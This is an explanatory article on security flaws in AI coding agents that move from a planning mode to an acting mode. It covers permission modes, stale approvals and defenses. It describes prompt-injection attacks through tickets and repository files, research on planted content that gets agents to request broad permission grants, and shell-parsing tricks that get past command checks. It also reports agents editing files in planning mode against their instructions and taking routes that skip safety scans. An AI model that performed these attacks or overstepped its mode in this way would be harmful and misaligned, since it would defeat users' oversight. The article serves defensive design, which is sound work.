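# Security vulnerabilities in AI agents that switch between planning and acting

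## How agents separate planning from acting

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours without human input. Companies use agents to fix and release software, browse the web, answer email and transfer money.

Many agents first investigate and write a plan under restricted permissions, then carry it out under wider ones once a person approves it. This lets the person stop a bad plan before it does any harm. But the agent gains permissions at the switch, and much of the arrangement's security depends on that moment. After the switch, the agent relies on an earlier check of the plan, the permissions or the state of the code, any of which may have changed since.

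### The model, the harness and the tool call

A language model on its own only writes text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness as the program that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results and repeats until the work is done. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a harness must add at least memory, so that one call can build on the last, and tools to act on the outside world. Products add much more. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes validators, permission boundaries and sandboxes among the parts. A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files, network and processes a program can reach.

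The model acts by sending the harness tool calls, each a structured request to run one operation, such as editing a file or sending a payment. To change a line of code, the model writes a call that names the editing tool, the file and the new text. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it, asks the user or refuses. In every case, the model receives a text description of the outcome and produces either another call or a final answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own agents' loop in the same terms.

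Joshi treats the model as an untrusted component whose reply is "a request, not a decision". Everything the model reads is also untrusted, including web pages, project files that a stranger may have written, extensions, and messages from other agents. All of it is treated as data until the harness has checked it against its permissions. A model's statement that it will leave the production system alone therefore doesn't protect that system, because only the harness can block a call.

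But harnesses have faults too. Joshi scored one desktop harness, Joshi's own product, against 30 design rules. It met 11, failed 14, and was not tested on the other 5. Joshi was the only rater and scored only one program, so the results are weak evidence about other harnesses, although Joshi had written the rules down and was looking for failures.

The most important harness setting here is the permission mode, which determines which tool calls run without asking, which need approval and which the harness refuses. In a planning mode, the agent may investigate and propose, but should not change anything. An acting mode is any permission mode in which the agent may change files, systems or accounts, even if the user has to approve each change. The permission mode determines whether a command starts, while a sandbox limits what the command can access once it is running.

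### One task from request to deployment

In a hypothetical example, customers of a payment service complain that they were charged twice, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent is modeled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because its documentation describes each stage in some detail.

The engineer starts the session in planning mode and types the request. The agent searches the repository for the code that handles charges, then reads that code and the customer's support ticket describing the problem. It may start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of the search. The agent eventually concludes that when the bank's answer arrives late, the service sends the charge again without checking whether the first attempt went through.

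In some agents, the model can start a switch between modes itself. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code gives the model one tool to enter planning mode and another to present its plan and leave that mode. The model needs the user's permission only to leave. This makes sense as long as planning mode is the more restricted of the two, since the user then has to consent only when permissions widen. Google's Gemini CLI, a comparable terminal agent, has the same pair of tools but requires the user to confirm entry as well.

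Next the agent writes its plan. It proposes to change the retry code so that it looks up the first charge before sending another, add a test in which the bank responds late, run the whole test suite, and deploy the new version. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) examined the implementation and found that the plan is a markdown file in a folder, with no structure beyond its text. An engineer can judge a plan in this form, but comparing it with a later tool call is much harder to do with ordinary software.

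Claude Code then shows the plan and asks the engineer how to proceed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the options. The engineer can accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, in which a second model reviews its actions. The engineer can also accept it but review every edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. It is also possible to change the plan in a text editor first. Accepting the plan either way also selects the permission mode for what follows, so an engineer who has focused on the retry code may choose a mode without considering it.

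After the switch, the harness checks tool calls against the rules of the new mode, and the model works from the plan file. It edits the retry code and adds the test. When it first runs the test suite, the engineer tells the harness not to ask about that command again. This creates a grant, which is a recorded permission, given once or as a standing rule, that later tool calls rely on. An old test now fails because it expected the second charge, so the agent adds a step to its plan to correct that test. This is replanning, a change of plan during execution that usually follows a failure or a new observation. The engineer has not seen the added step. Once the tests pass, the agent deploys.

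These steps differ in what they can damage. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo the edit. The harness cannot undo changes to databases, outside services or deployments. Running the test suite looks harmless, but it executes whatever code the repository contains, and that code can write files or open network connections. Security therefore depends on an action's effects, meaning everything it changes or discloses, including through the programs it starts.

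### When a checked fact goes stale

Planning before acting can expose an agent to what computer security has long called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then relies on it as if it still held.

The textbook case comes from the Unix operating system. An ordinary user asks a program that runs with administrator rights to write to a file. The program confirms that the user may write to the file of that name, then opens the file by name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, which the user could not have changed directly. The program follows the link and, because it has administrator rights, overwrites the password file. The check was correct when it was made, but the name referred to a different file by the time the program opened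 it. The usual fix is to make sure that the program checks and opens the same file. The program can give up its extra rights before it opens the file, so that the operating system checks and opens it in a single operation, or it can open the file first and then inspect the file it has opened.

On Unix, the attacker has to hit a gap of a tiny fraction of a second. With an agent, the gap lasts at least as long as a person needs to read the plan, and often much longer, since the agent may deploy an hour after the approval. The gap can also cause problems without an attacker. If an engineer approves a plan at 10:00 to release a small repair to the retry code, a colleague might merge an unfinished change to the currency conversion into the same branch at 10:15. When the agent deploys the branch at 11:00, as planned, it also releases the unfinished change, which the engineer never approved.

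Other facts can go stale in the same way. Someone may alter the plan file after the engineer has read it. The standing grant for the test command still applies after the agent has rewritten the script that the command runs. The session may be in a different mode from the one the user remembers. The engineer wants approval binding, the guarantee that the action that runs is the one the person approved. A plan in prose does not provide this guarantee, because "deploy the new version" does not specify which version.

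### Two designs that share the word "plan"

So far, "plan" has meant what the agent produces in planning mode. Security researchers also use the word for an architecture that works quite differently, so a buyer who hears that an agent "plans first" should ask which one the seller means.

Planning mode is a permission setting that a user or the agent switches on and off during a session. While it is on, the agent can read whatever it needs and bases its plan on what it reads. The mode is meant to stop the agent from changing anything until a person has reviewed and approved the plan, though harnesses vary in how firmly they enforce this. The review can prevent mistakes such as acting on a misread request, making a repair in the wrong file, or restructuring the billing tables when the engineer only wanted a diagnosis.

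In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes the whole plan before it reads any untrusted data. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes two main parts, a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a strong model, turns the user's request into a structured list of steps, each of which can name its task and the tool it needs. The executor then carries out the steps one at a time, and can be a smaller model or plain code with no model. Some systems add a human or automated verifier that inspects the plan before execution.

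Plan-then-execute addresses prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text. Del Rosario and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which a malicious user instructs the agent, from indirect injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a page, a PDF, an email or the response of an online service. They consider indirect injection more insidious. For the payment service, the obvious place to hide instructions is a support ticket, because any customer can file one. A ticket could describe a real double charge and then tell the agent to make another change to the code.

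Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model writes a thought, makes a tool call, observes the result, and uses it to form the next thought. An instruction in any tool result can therefore redirect everything that follows. Under plan-then-execute, the agent has already listed its steps when the hostile text arrives. The text can still corrupt the data passed between steps, but Del Rosario and colleagues argue that it cannot add a step.

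Each design leaves open a problem that the other addresses. In planning mode, the agent reads the ticket before it writes the plan, so an instruction in the ticket can end up as a reasonable-looking line in the plan, and the engineer has to notice it. A plan-then-execute agent may have misunderstood the request, and nobody sees the plan before the executor begins unless the builder has added a human verifier.

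An agent could combine both, which seems sensible for some work, but debugging is an awkward fit. The engineer's request does not identify the file containing the fault, so a plan written before the agent reads anything could contain little more than "find the cause, correct it, run the tests, deploy", which leaves nearly every decision to the executor. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge this rigidity. They recommend the pattern for long tasks with interdependent steps, such as financial reporting, and allow the agent to revise the plan or run a small ReAct loop inside a step. Both allowances let untrusted text influence decisions again, within limits. This is probably why coding agents tend to offer planning as a mode.

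### Claude Code's six modes in late 2026

Planning mode is one of several permission modes, and in Claude Code it is no longer the one a cautious product would be expected to start in. The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of the start of December 2026. The mode configured as `default` appears as "Manual" in the user interface.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What Anthropic recommends it for |
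|---|---|---|
| `default` (Manual) | File reads inside the working directories, and a few other actions such as starting a subagent | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common filesystem commands | Code that the user is reviewing along the way |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Exploring a codebase before changing it |
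| `auto` | Everything, with safety checks in the background | Long tasks, fewer interruptions |
| `dontAsk` | File reads inside the working directories and tools that the user approved in advance; the harness refuses almost anything that would otherwise prompt | Automated test systems and scripts |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Apart from `plan`, these are all acting modes, and they differ mainly in how calls are reviewed. In Manual mode the user reviews them, `dontAsk` checks them against a list drawn up beforehand, `auto` uses a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier, and `bypassPermissions` runs them with almost no review. Users and organisations can add their own rules. A rule that denies a tool holds in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`. No mode automatically approves certain actions, such as commands that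 the harness recognises as deleting critical directories, although a user can turn off the prompt for those commands in `bypassPermissions`.

Claude Code's `default` mode is no longer the one it starts in by default. From version 2.1.283 on, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in `auto` mode. Anthropic had already made this change for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic (2026) records in its changelog for 28 September that the change applies on every plan and with every cloud provider, unless another starting mode has been configured. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company justifies the change partly on the grounds that users had come to approve nearly every prompt. In auto mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in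 a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

If an engineer at the payment company opens a terminal and types the request without changing any settings, there is therefore no planning phase unless the engineer or the agent starts one. The agent reads, edits and runs the tests in a single mode. The classifier would probably block the deployment, since Anthropic lists production deployments among the actions it blocks by default. Because such a session has no single switch from planning to acting, the harness has to separate the two at each tool call.

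When Ronacher wrote in December 2025, the coding agent pi had no planning mode and its competitor Amp was removing its own.

Non-interactive sessions follow different permission rules from interactive ones, and those rules have changed. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic made `auto` the default mode for non-interactive sessions that run through outside cloud providers or with telemetry off. On 16 October, it changed the default back to Manual. A team whose nightly job relied on that default would have had two different permission modes within three weeks without editing its configuration. Teams can avoid this by setting the mode with `--permission-mode` each time the job starts.

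## Listing the modes, the transitions and who can influence them

The team with the nightly job probably would not have thought that a vendor's changed default could switch its agent's mode. Such possibilities belong in a threat model, which records what a system has to protect, who could interfere with it and what each of them can reach. For an agent with modes, a builder lists the modes and every event that moves the agent between them, then notes who can cause each event and what the agent carries over into the new mode.

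### Drawing up the list

The list should contain only modes that the harness enforces. Typing "only plan for now" does not put the agent in planning mode because, as Anthropic notes, a prompt doesn't change what Claude Code allows. A mode's name can also be misleading. When planning mode is used in a terminal session where the user has made `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing but no longer blocks edits. The list should include that combination as a separate entry.

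Approving a plan is the obvious way to change the mode, but a start-up flag, a settings file, a key press or an administrator can also change it. Replanning and starting a subagent may not change the mode, but the list should include them because an earlier approval may not cover the new step or the new agent.

The person who performs a step is often not the only one who influences it. The engineer approves the plan, but the agent wrote it after reading a customer's ticket. It helps to decide what each source should be used for. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, gives the example of an outside tool that may report a weather value but may not write a lasting instruction. Similarly, the ticket is decent evidence of when the double charge happened, but it should not determine which file the agent edits. For scheduled work, the builder also has to record whether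 anyone is there to answer a question. Under Joshi's rule, a turn counts as watched only if a person's message started it, since a chat that someone opened in the afternoon may still be running at midnight.

Plan text, conversation, grants, credentials and cached facts make up most of what crosses a boundary. How much crosses is partly a design choice. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents split into a planner and an executor, includes settings where the two share one memory, keep separate memories or keep none, and one where only the planner remembers earlier steps. An optional setting in Claude Code lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving the plan, which would stop the ticket's wording from carrying over into acting mode.

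Credentials are easy to overlook because a mode change usually doesn't affect them. If the deployment key is in the terminal's environment, the agent may be able to reach it while planning. Cached facts cause a different problem. Schwarz (2025) warns in *Unvalidated Trust* that stored content can re-enter processing without being evaluated again.

Grants need the most detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for permission that has become broader, harder to attribute or less limited in time by the time a tool uses it. A builder can only notice drift if the list includes each grant's original limits. The paper suggests recording the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate.

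### The payment-service agent's transitions

The table below applies the method to the payment-service agent. It assumes that `auto` mode is available, `bypassPermissions` is not, and the company also runs a nightly job. The mode changes follow Anthropic's *Permission modes*, but the company's details are hypothetical.

| Event | Change of mode | Who can cause or influence it | What crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
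| Engineer starts a session in planning mode | None → `plan` | Engineer; anyone who can edit the repository's settings file | Standing grants, credentials in the environment |
| Engineer accepts the plan | `plan` → `auto` or Manual | Engineer; anyone whose text shaped the plan | Plan file, conversation, facts about the code |
| Engineer presses the mode key with no approval prompt open | `plan` → `auto` | Anyone at the keyboard | Conversation, perhaps a plan that nobody has approved |
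| Engineer approves a command and chooses to switch to `auto` | Manual → `auto` | Engineer; the agent, whose command brought up the prompt | Conversation, narrow grants |
| Classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total | `auto` → paused, with prompts | Anyone whose text steers the agent towards blocked actions; a classifier that lacks context | The pending action; approving it resumes `auto` |
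| Administrator turns `auto` off | `auto` → another mode | Administrator | Conversation, narrow grants, and broad grants that come back into force |
| A test or service fails and the agent replans | No change | Anyone who can cause the failure; chance | Approval of the old plan, grants, earlier check results |
| Harness summarises a long conversation | No change | Anyone who can lengthen it, for example with large files | A summary, which may omit limits the engineer stated |
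| Agent starts a subagent | `auto` → `auto`, in a second agent | The model; text that influenced it | Task description, the session's permission rules |
| Scheduler starts the nightly job | None → Manual, unless the job sets a mode | Whoever edits the job or its settings; the vendor, by changing a default | Standing grants, the job account's credentials |

Some of these rows would surprise an engineer who had only read the list of modes. Shift+Tab approves the plan if the approval prompt is open. If no prompt is open, the same key leaves planning mode and, in this configuration, enters `auto` without asking for confirmation, so the engineer can move from planning to acting without accepting a plan.

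Leaving `auto` can also weaken oversight. When a session enters `auto`, Claude Code suspends broad grants that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as one for every Python command, and it restores them when the session leaves. If the engineer had such a grant and switched to Manual for closer control, those commands would run without review by either the classifier or the engineer. The list of transitions should therefore record which grants are in force as well as the mode.

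A repository's settings file can also set the starting mode. Claude Code ignores `auto` and `bypassPermissions` in that file but accepts other values, including `acceptEdits`. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that before version 2.1.53 a repository could select `bypassPermissions` and so skip the question of whether the user trusted the folder.

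A less obvious risk is that summarizing the conversation can remove a limit the engineer has set. If the engineer types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats this as a limit and looks for it in the conversation at every check, but the harness may drop the message when it shortens the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### Who might interfere, and from where

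Most attacks on agents arrive as text. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) considers an attacker who can write or rename files in a repository, such as a malicious maintainer, a contributor with a pull request or someone who has compromised one of the project's dependencies. The attacker cannot directly change the agent's system prompt or intercept its network traffic, but the developer has already granted permissions, so the agent may run some tools without asking.

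An attacker can influence an agent just by placing content where the agent will read it, for example in an issue or a web page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) ranks attackers by capability and puts those who can do only this at the bottom, followed by publishers of tools and extensions, and then attackers who can intercept network traffic. A payment customer who files a ticket belongs on the lowest level. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a repository's owner may trigger the planted text while acting in good faith.

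The author of a web page also controls when the page changes. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who alters the page after a browsing agent looks at it but before the agent clicks. The attack uses no prompt injection, so a filter for hidden instructions would not detect it.

A low-privilege user is more dangerous if they can start a task. If the payment company let every new ticket launch the agent, each customer could choose both the text and the time, and the agent would act with the company's permissions. Some software projects already work this way through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, found explicit control over who may start the job in only 21 of 1,033 reusable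 components, although nearly a third of those turned out to use no language model. The fix is to check who is asking before the agent starts and to give the job only the permissions that an outsider's request warrants.

The attacker can also plant instructions and wait for a user with more privileges to have an agent process them. AppOmni, a security company, tested this on the business platform ServiceNow, where agents by default run with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction. A low-privilege account planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process that ticket, agents copied into it the contents of another ticket that the low-privilege account could not open. AppOmni recommends requiring supervision for privileged tools and putting agents with powerful tools in separate teams.

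An attacker who can make a service fail may not need to write anything. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, assume an attacker who cannot touch the prompts, the tools or the records of earlier checks, and can only interrupt a protective service such as a backup or a content scanner. For example, the attacker could use up a request quota that the scanner shares with another application. The agent then has to decide whether to wait, stop or find another route, and the attacker hopes it will take a route that omits the check.

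These failures can also happen without an attacker. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a developer who approves an exact command to commit some work. The repository has a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, and this one adds every changed file. When the agent later runs the approved command during an ordinary refactoring, the commit also includes an edit to a scratch file that the developer never meant to commit. Wang planted the hook for the experiment, so the results don't show how often this harm occurs in everyday use, but hooks like this are common enough. Jiang and colleagues describe an everyday case in which an advertisement on the Forbes homepage loads late and covers the spot where the agent is about to click. Builders who list only attackers will miss such cases, and so will any defence that looks for malicious intent.

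### Six properties to keep

The transitions and attacker positions together suggest which properties must hold whichever path the agent takes. Each row of the table gives one such property and the class of exploit that breaks it. The classes include accidents as well as attacks.

| Property | Class of exploit | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Planning has no effects | Effects during planning | The agent runs the tests "to investigate", and a test script writes to the billing database |
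| Only a trusted party can widen permissions | Unauthorised widening | A contributor's settings file makes sessions start in `acceptEdits` |
| Untrusted data does not choose the plan | Plan injection | An instruction in a ticket becomes a reasonable-looking step |
| What runs is what the person approved | Approval mismatch | The engineer approves a commit, and a hook adds another file to it |
| Facts relied on still hold at the moment of action | Stale facts (TOCTOU) | A colleague merges unfinished code between approval and deployment |
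| Safeguards survive a change of plan | Lost safeguards | The scan for leaked keys fails, and the agent deploys without it |

Disclosing data counts as an effect, so an agent that changes nothing can still break the planning property by putting customer data into a web search. The model cannot be the trusted party that widens permissions. *KAIJU* (2026), which describes a gate between a model and its tools, argues that a model able to set its own level of permitted action would in effect be approving its own actions.

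A debugging agent has to read the ticket before it can plan, so under a workable version of the third property, the agent takes facts from the ticket but chooses its steps and tools according to the engineer's request.

An approval can fail because the engineer saw a misleading description, or because the description was accurate but the harness ran something else. Wang defines the second failure formally. Let G be a grant, c a later tool call, E(c, σ) the effects of running c in environment state σ, and Perm_G(c) the effects that G permits. The approval fails if the harness runs c without asking again and either c lies outside G or E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c). In the commit example, the call matches the grant exactly, but its effects exceed what the grant permits.

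Jiang et al. define a stale fact in similar terms. They write Bind(a, s) for the thing that action a refers to in state s. If s_c is the state at the check and s_u is the state at use, the flaw requires both s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). A page or code branch can therefore change harmlessly as long as the action still refers to the same thing. The colleague's merge meets both conditions, because "deploy the branch" now refers to different code.

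The two definitions overlap, since σ is the state when the call runs and may have changed since the approval. Most cases can be separated by asking whether the action would have matched the approval if it had run immediately. The commit would not have matched, because the hook was already there. The deployment would have matched at 10:00, so its problem is a stale fact. Facts other than code can also change. The method in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) also checks, when the action takes effect, who is acting and under whose authority, which policy applies and whether anyone has revoked the permission.

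An agent can keep its safeguards when its plan changes without repeating the original steps. Ma and colleagues would accept a different scanner, as long as it establishes the same condition before the sensitive action. They also consider it correct for the agent to stop when it has no safe way to continue.

### Why one incident can break several properties

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, planted content in repositories that led coding agents, during routine tasks, to request standing grants much wider than the work needed. If the user agrees, whoever planted the content has in effect widened the agent's permissions. The harness can later run a harmful command under the grant without asking, although the user meant to allow only a harmless download. The agents requested the grant the attack targeted in 58% of test cases, but the researchers assumed the user's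 consent and did not measure how often people give it.

The failures are linked because each stage tends to accept what the previous one produced, which Schwarz calls trust inheritance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, traces several kinds of incident to a related cause: the agent's state becomes more or less trustworthy as it takes in new material, but its permissions stay fixed. Once a bad step is in the plan, the engineer's approval makes it look legitimate, and a standing permission lets the agent repeat it.

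A control at any of these points might interrupt the sequence, but repairing one property does not restore the others. Even with perfect approval binding, the agent would run an injected step that the engineer had approved, and a perfect filter for injected text would not address the colleague's merge. Incident reports should therefore name every property that failed. If a team records only prompt injection for an incident like the one Yang and colleagues describe, it may clean up the repository but leave the broad grant in the user's settings, where the next session will rely on it.

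## Making the planning phase read-only in fact

An engineer who puts the payment-service agent in planning mode expects the code and the database to stay unchanged until someone approves a plan. The model can still send a call that would change them, by mistake or because of an instruction in a ticket. Whether the call succeeds depends on how the builder enforces the mode. Builders commonly use four methods, alone or in combination.

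| Method | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Writes by a model that follows the instruction | Any write the model attempts anyway | A little space in the prompt |
| No writing tools on the planner's list | Direct edits | Effects of the tools that remain, above all a shell | The planner cannot run tests or other programs |
| Check in the harness before each call | Calls that the harness recognises as writes | Effects that the text of the call does not reveal | Interruptions or a second model's review, and regular repairs |
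| Operating-system sandbox | Writes and connections beyond the set limits, by any program inside it | Tools that run outside it, and whatever the limits allow | Setup, and programs that fail under the limits |

### Claude Code's planning mode in 2025 and now

In December 2025, Ronacher found that Claude Code used a short prompt, with recurring reminders, to prohibit every edit during planning except to the plan file. The file-editing tool was still available to the model, which used it to write the plan. Ronacher had assumed that the tools became read-only during planning, but could see no enforcement beyond the prompt and reminders.

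According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Claude Code harness blocks edits in most sessions until the user approves the plan. Commands on a built-in read-only list run without an approval prompt. Where auto mode is available, the classifier reviews other shell commands; otherwise, the user reviews them.

Ronacher usually grants every permission, though, so he may have been looking at a terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available, where Claude Code still doesn't block edits. He recalls in the same post that planning mode at first kept asking for approval because it did not inherit those permissions, which suggests that the harness was already checking some calls.

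Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, reports that the release of 16 July 2026 fixed a fault that had let planning mode run file-modifying commands without authorisation. From that version until 2.1.217, sessions without `bypassPermissions` prompted the user to approve every command outside the read-only list, even when the classifier could have reviewed it.

Ronacher's description is therefore out of date for most sessions, but it still fits those with `bypassPermissions` available. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Nobody has published how many of those users then switch to planning, but any who do so in a terminal have little more than an instruction protecting their files. An organisation can prevent this by disabling `bypassPermissions` in its managed settings, and an individual user can prevent it by starting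 planning sessions without that mode available.

Anthropic's kit for building other agents on Claude Code handles the combination of planning mode and `bypassPermissions` differently. The TypeScript version sends file edits during planning to an approval function that the builder writes, even if the builder has made `bypassPermissions` available. That function must refuse edits throughout planning. If it approves every request, planning mode is again only an instruction to the model.

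### Edits in Cursor's planning mode

Reports from users of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, show what can happen when a model ignores the reminder. *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, a post on Cursor's support forum, concerns a build from December 2025. The user had let the agent make two test edits, and the program then crashed. When the user switched back to planning mode and sent the crash output, the agent edited a source file and compiled the program. A reminder in its context prohibited edits in almost the same words Ronacher had found in Claude Code.

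In the post, the model explains that it was in "debugging momentum" and had not rechecked the mode. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards. A Cursor employee also suspected that the earlier actions had confused the model, and recommended short chats on a single task. The user replied that a button labelled "Plan" ought to work.

Similar reports followed. Staff described the behaviour as a known issue in their replies to *Plan mode triggers code changes*, about a February 2026 build, and *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, about a March build. *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode* is about an April build. As in the December report, the agent had already been making changes in that chat. In another thread, *System is making changes in Plan mode*, staff confirmed that the agent should not write code before the user presses Build, and escalated the report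 as a regression.

These posts show that in several builds the editor could apply an edit while in planning mode, but not how often this happens, since people rarely report planning sessions that went well. The suggested workarounds, such as starting a fresh chat, may make the model less likely to attempt an edit, but they don't block an edit it does attempt.

### A planner with no tools that write

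*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that plans without access to editing tools. The main agent hands planning to a subagent called the Planner when the user types a planning command or the request appears to call for a design. The harness builds the Planner's tool list in advance from an allowlist of read-only tools. The Planner can open files, search code, list folders and look up symbol definitions.

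The Planner begins with an empty conversation. It explores the code, weighs the possible changes, and writes a plan that covers the goal, the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result. It then gives the location of the plan file to the main agent, which shows the plan to the user. If the user wants a revision, the main agent can start the Planner again with the user's comments. The empty conversation may help because it leaves out the earlier edits that Cursor's staff suspected of confusing the model.

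OpenDev's first design was closer to Claude Code's. It had separate tools for entering planning mode, leaving it, creating a plan and editing one. The agent sometimes failed to leave the mode and couldn't write until somebody intervened. This is safer than an unapproved edit, but users who keep having to free a stuck agent will probably stop using the mode. In the new design, the main agent never enters a restricted mode, so it can't get stuck in one.

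The Planner could still attempt a write even though its tool list contains no writing tools, so Bui's argument that it cannot is slightly too strong. A model can produce a call to any tool name, including one from a project file, and all of OpenDev's agents share one registry of tools. The harness should also refuse any call to a tool that is not on the calling agent's own list.

A small experiment supports combining a filtered tool list with a permission check. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, tested a subagent in a harness of that name. With both protections, the subagent could see none of five tools that might have let it escape its restrictions, and the harness blocked an unauthorised action. Without them, it could see all five, and the action went through. Yu ran only one case each way and did not test the protections separately, so the result does not show how much either contributes.

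OpenDev's main agent keeps its full set of tools throughout, so the Planner's restriction covers only the work that the main agent hands to it. The restriction doesn't apply if the main agent starts editing directly. The Planner also needs write access to save its plan, and a builder who copies the design should limit that access to the folder for plans.

The main drawback is that the Planner can't run anything. With only reading tools, it could not reproduce the double charge in the payment service, and would have to find the cause from the code alone. Giving it a shell would solve this, but a shell can start almost any program, including ones that edit files.

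### Checking the mode before the grants

If the planner needs a shell, or shares its tools with the acting phase, the harness has to decide call by call. The order of its checks then matters, because the user may have left standing grants from earlier work. Metis tests for planning mode before it consults any of them. For a call u in state σ, which includes the current mode and the stored rules, it returns a decision d(u, σ) of allow, ask or deny. The first of these conditions that applies determines the decision:

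1. The session is in planning mode.
2. The call touches a path or secret that Metis protects in every mode.
3. A stored rule matches the call.
4. The call reaches outside the permitted folders.
5. None of the above applies, so the current mode's default decides.

Suppose that last week, in an acting mode, the engineer allowed the agent to edit anything in the billing folder without asking. Today, in planning mode, the agent calls the editing tool on the retry code in that folder. If a harness checks stored rules first, it finds that permission and changes the file before anyone has seen a plan. Metis first checks whether the session is in planning mode and the call would write. Both are true here, so it blocks the call without checking the stored permission.

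If the engineer later approves a plan and the session moves to Manual mode, the same call passes the first two conditions because the session is no longer planning and the file is not protected. It then matches the grant and runs. Planning mode only suspended the grant, so the engineer may want to revoke it before the switch.

A system that followed the list literally would also decide every read at the first condition, including an attempt to read a password file. Yu explains that each condition can have further tests. A builder who adopts this order should make the planning check refuse writes and pass reads on to the check for secrets.

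Claude Code checks edits in a similar order but is less strict about shell commands. According to Anthropic, it runs the user's own scripts first, then checks deny rules, rules that require asking the user, the permission mode, and finally allow rules. During planning, editing a source file requires approval even when an allow rule matches the request. A shell command goes to the classifier only if no allow rule approves it. In the payment example, the engineer's standing grant for the test command would let the agent run the tests while planning, and a test script could write to the billing database. The engineer can prevent this by removing the grant before planning or adding a deny rule.

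Yu tested Metis's permission decisions on ten handwritten cases, one authorised and one unauthorised for each of five ways to reach a tool, including a built-in editor, the shell and outside tool servers. All ten decisions were correct. None of the calls ran, so the test covers only the harness's decisions, not what the tools would have done. Yu also says that Metis does not protect against a tool that misstates its effects, and that a gate can miss an effect the agent can cause by another route.

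### Why the text of a command is weak evidence

A call to a file-editing tool is a write. A shell command is harder to judge because it is a small program in a language with many ways to express the same thing. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, which documents a coding agent for data work, gives `find` as an example of a read-only command that planning mode permits. `find` normally lists files, but it has options that delete them or start other programs, so the harness has to check the options as well as the name. Even then, a permitted command can have hidden effects through the scripts it runs.

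No checker can classify every command correctly, because deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever write to a file is as hard as deciding whether it will ever stop. So a practical checker has to block some harmless commands or allow some harmful ones.

The checker may also misread the command. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, reviews five security advisories on coding agents and a related kit that appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. Two of them concern a harness that interpreted a command differently from the shell:

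- Mistral Vibe analysed the command's structure before running it, but an attacker could hide part of a command where the analysis saw only harmless text. Version 2.25.4 fixes this.
- Roo Code simplified the command before comparing it with the user's list of permitted commands, and removed too much. With automatic approval switched on, it could approve one command while the shell ran another. Its developers archived the project in May 2026, so no fix is coming, and Cornelißen advises users to move to a maintained agent.

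Command checks could not have prevented two further cases. JetBrains's Junie CLI before version 26.8.3 could run code through an untrusted project's configuration of outside tool servers. Z.ai's ZCode connected to any tool servers a project listed as soon as the user opened the project, without asking first. A planning mode that restricts the model's calls does not restrict programs that the harness starts itself, so the harness should ask the user before it loads servers from an unfamiliar project.

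Even a well-maintained checker needs frequent repairs. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed a gap that could hide part of a shell command from Claude Code's permission checks. In November, it extended the checks on the copy and move commands to cases where the agent writes out the program's full path. It also added a permission prompt for unusual options on a command that finds where a program is located. These repairs are reasons to install updates promptly and not to rely on the checker alone.

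Two design choices make errors less likely. One is to treat as unsafe any command that the checker cannot interpret. Anthropic says that when users turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the project, Claude Code prompts them about any command its parser can't trace, even if the command names no outside file. The other is to leave the shell out of planning and offer separate tools for common tasks, such as reading the commit history. Each tool starts one fixed program with arguments that the harness has checked, so no shell interprets the text a second time.

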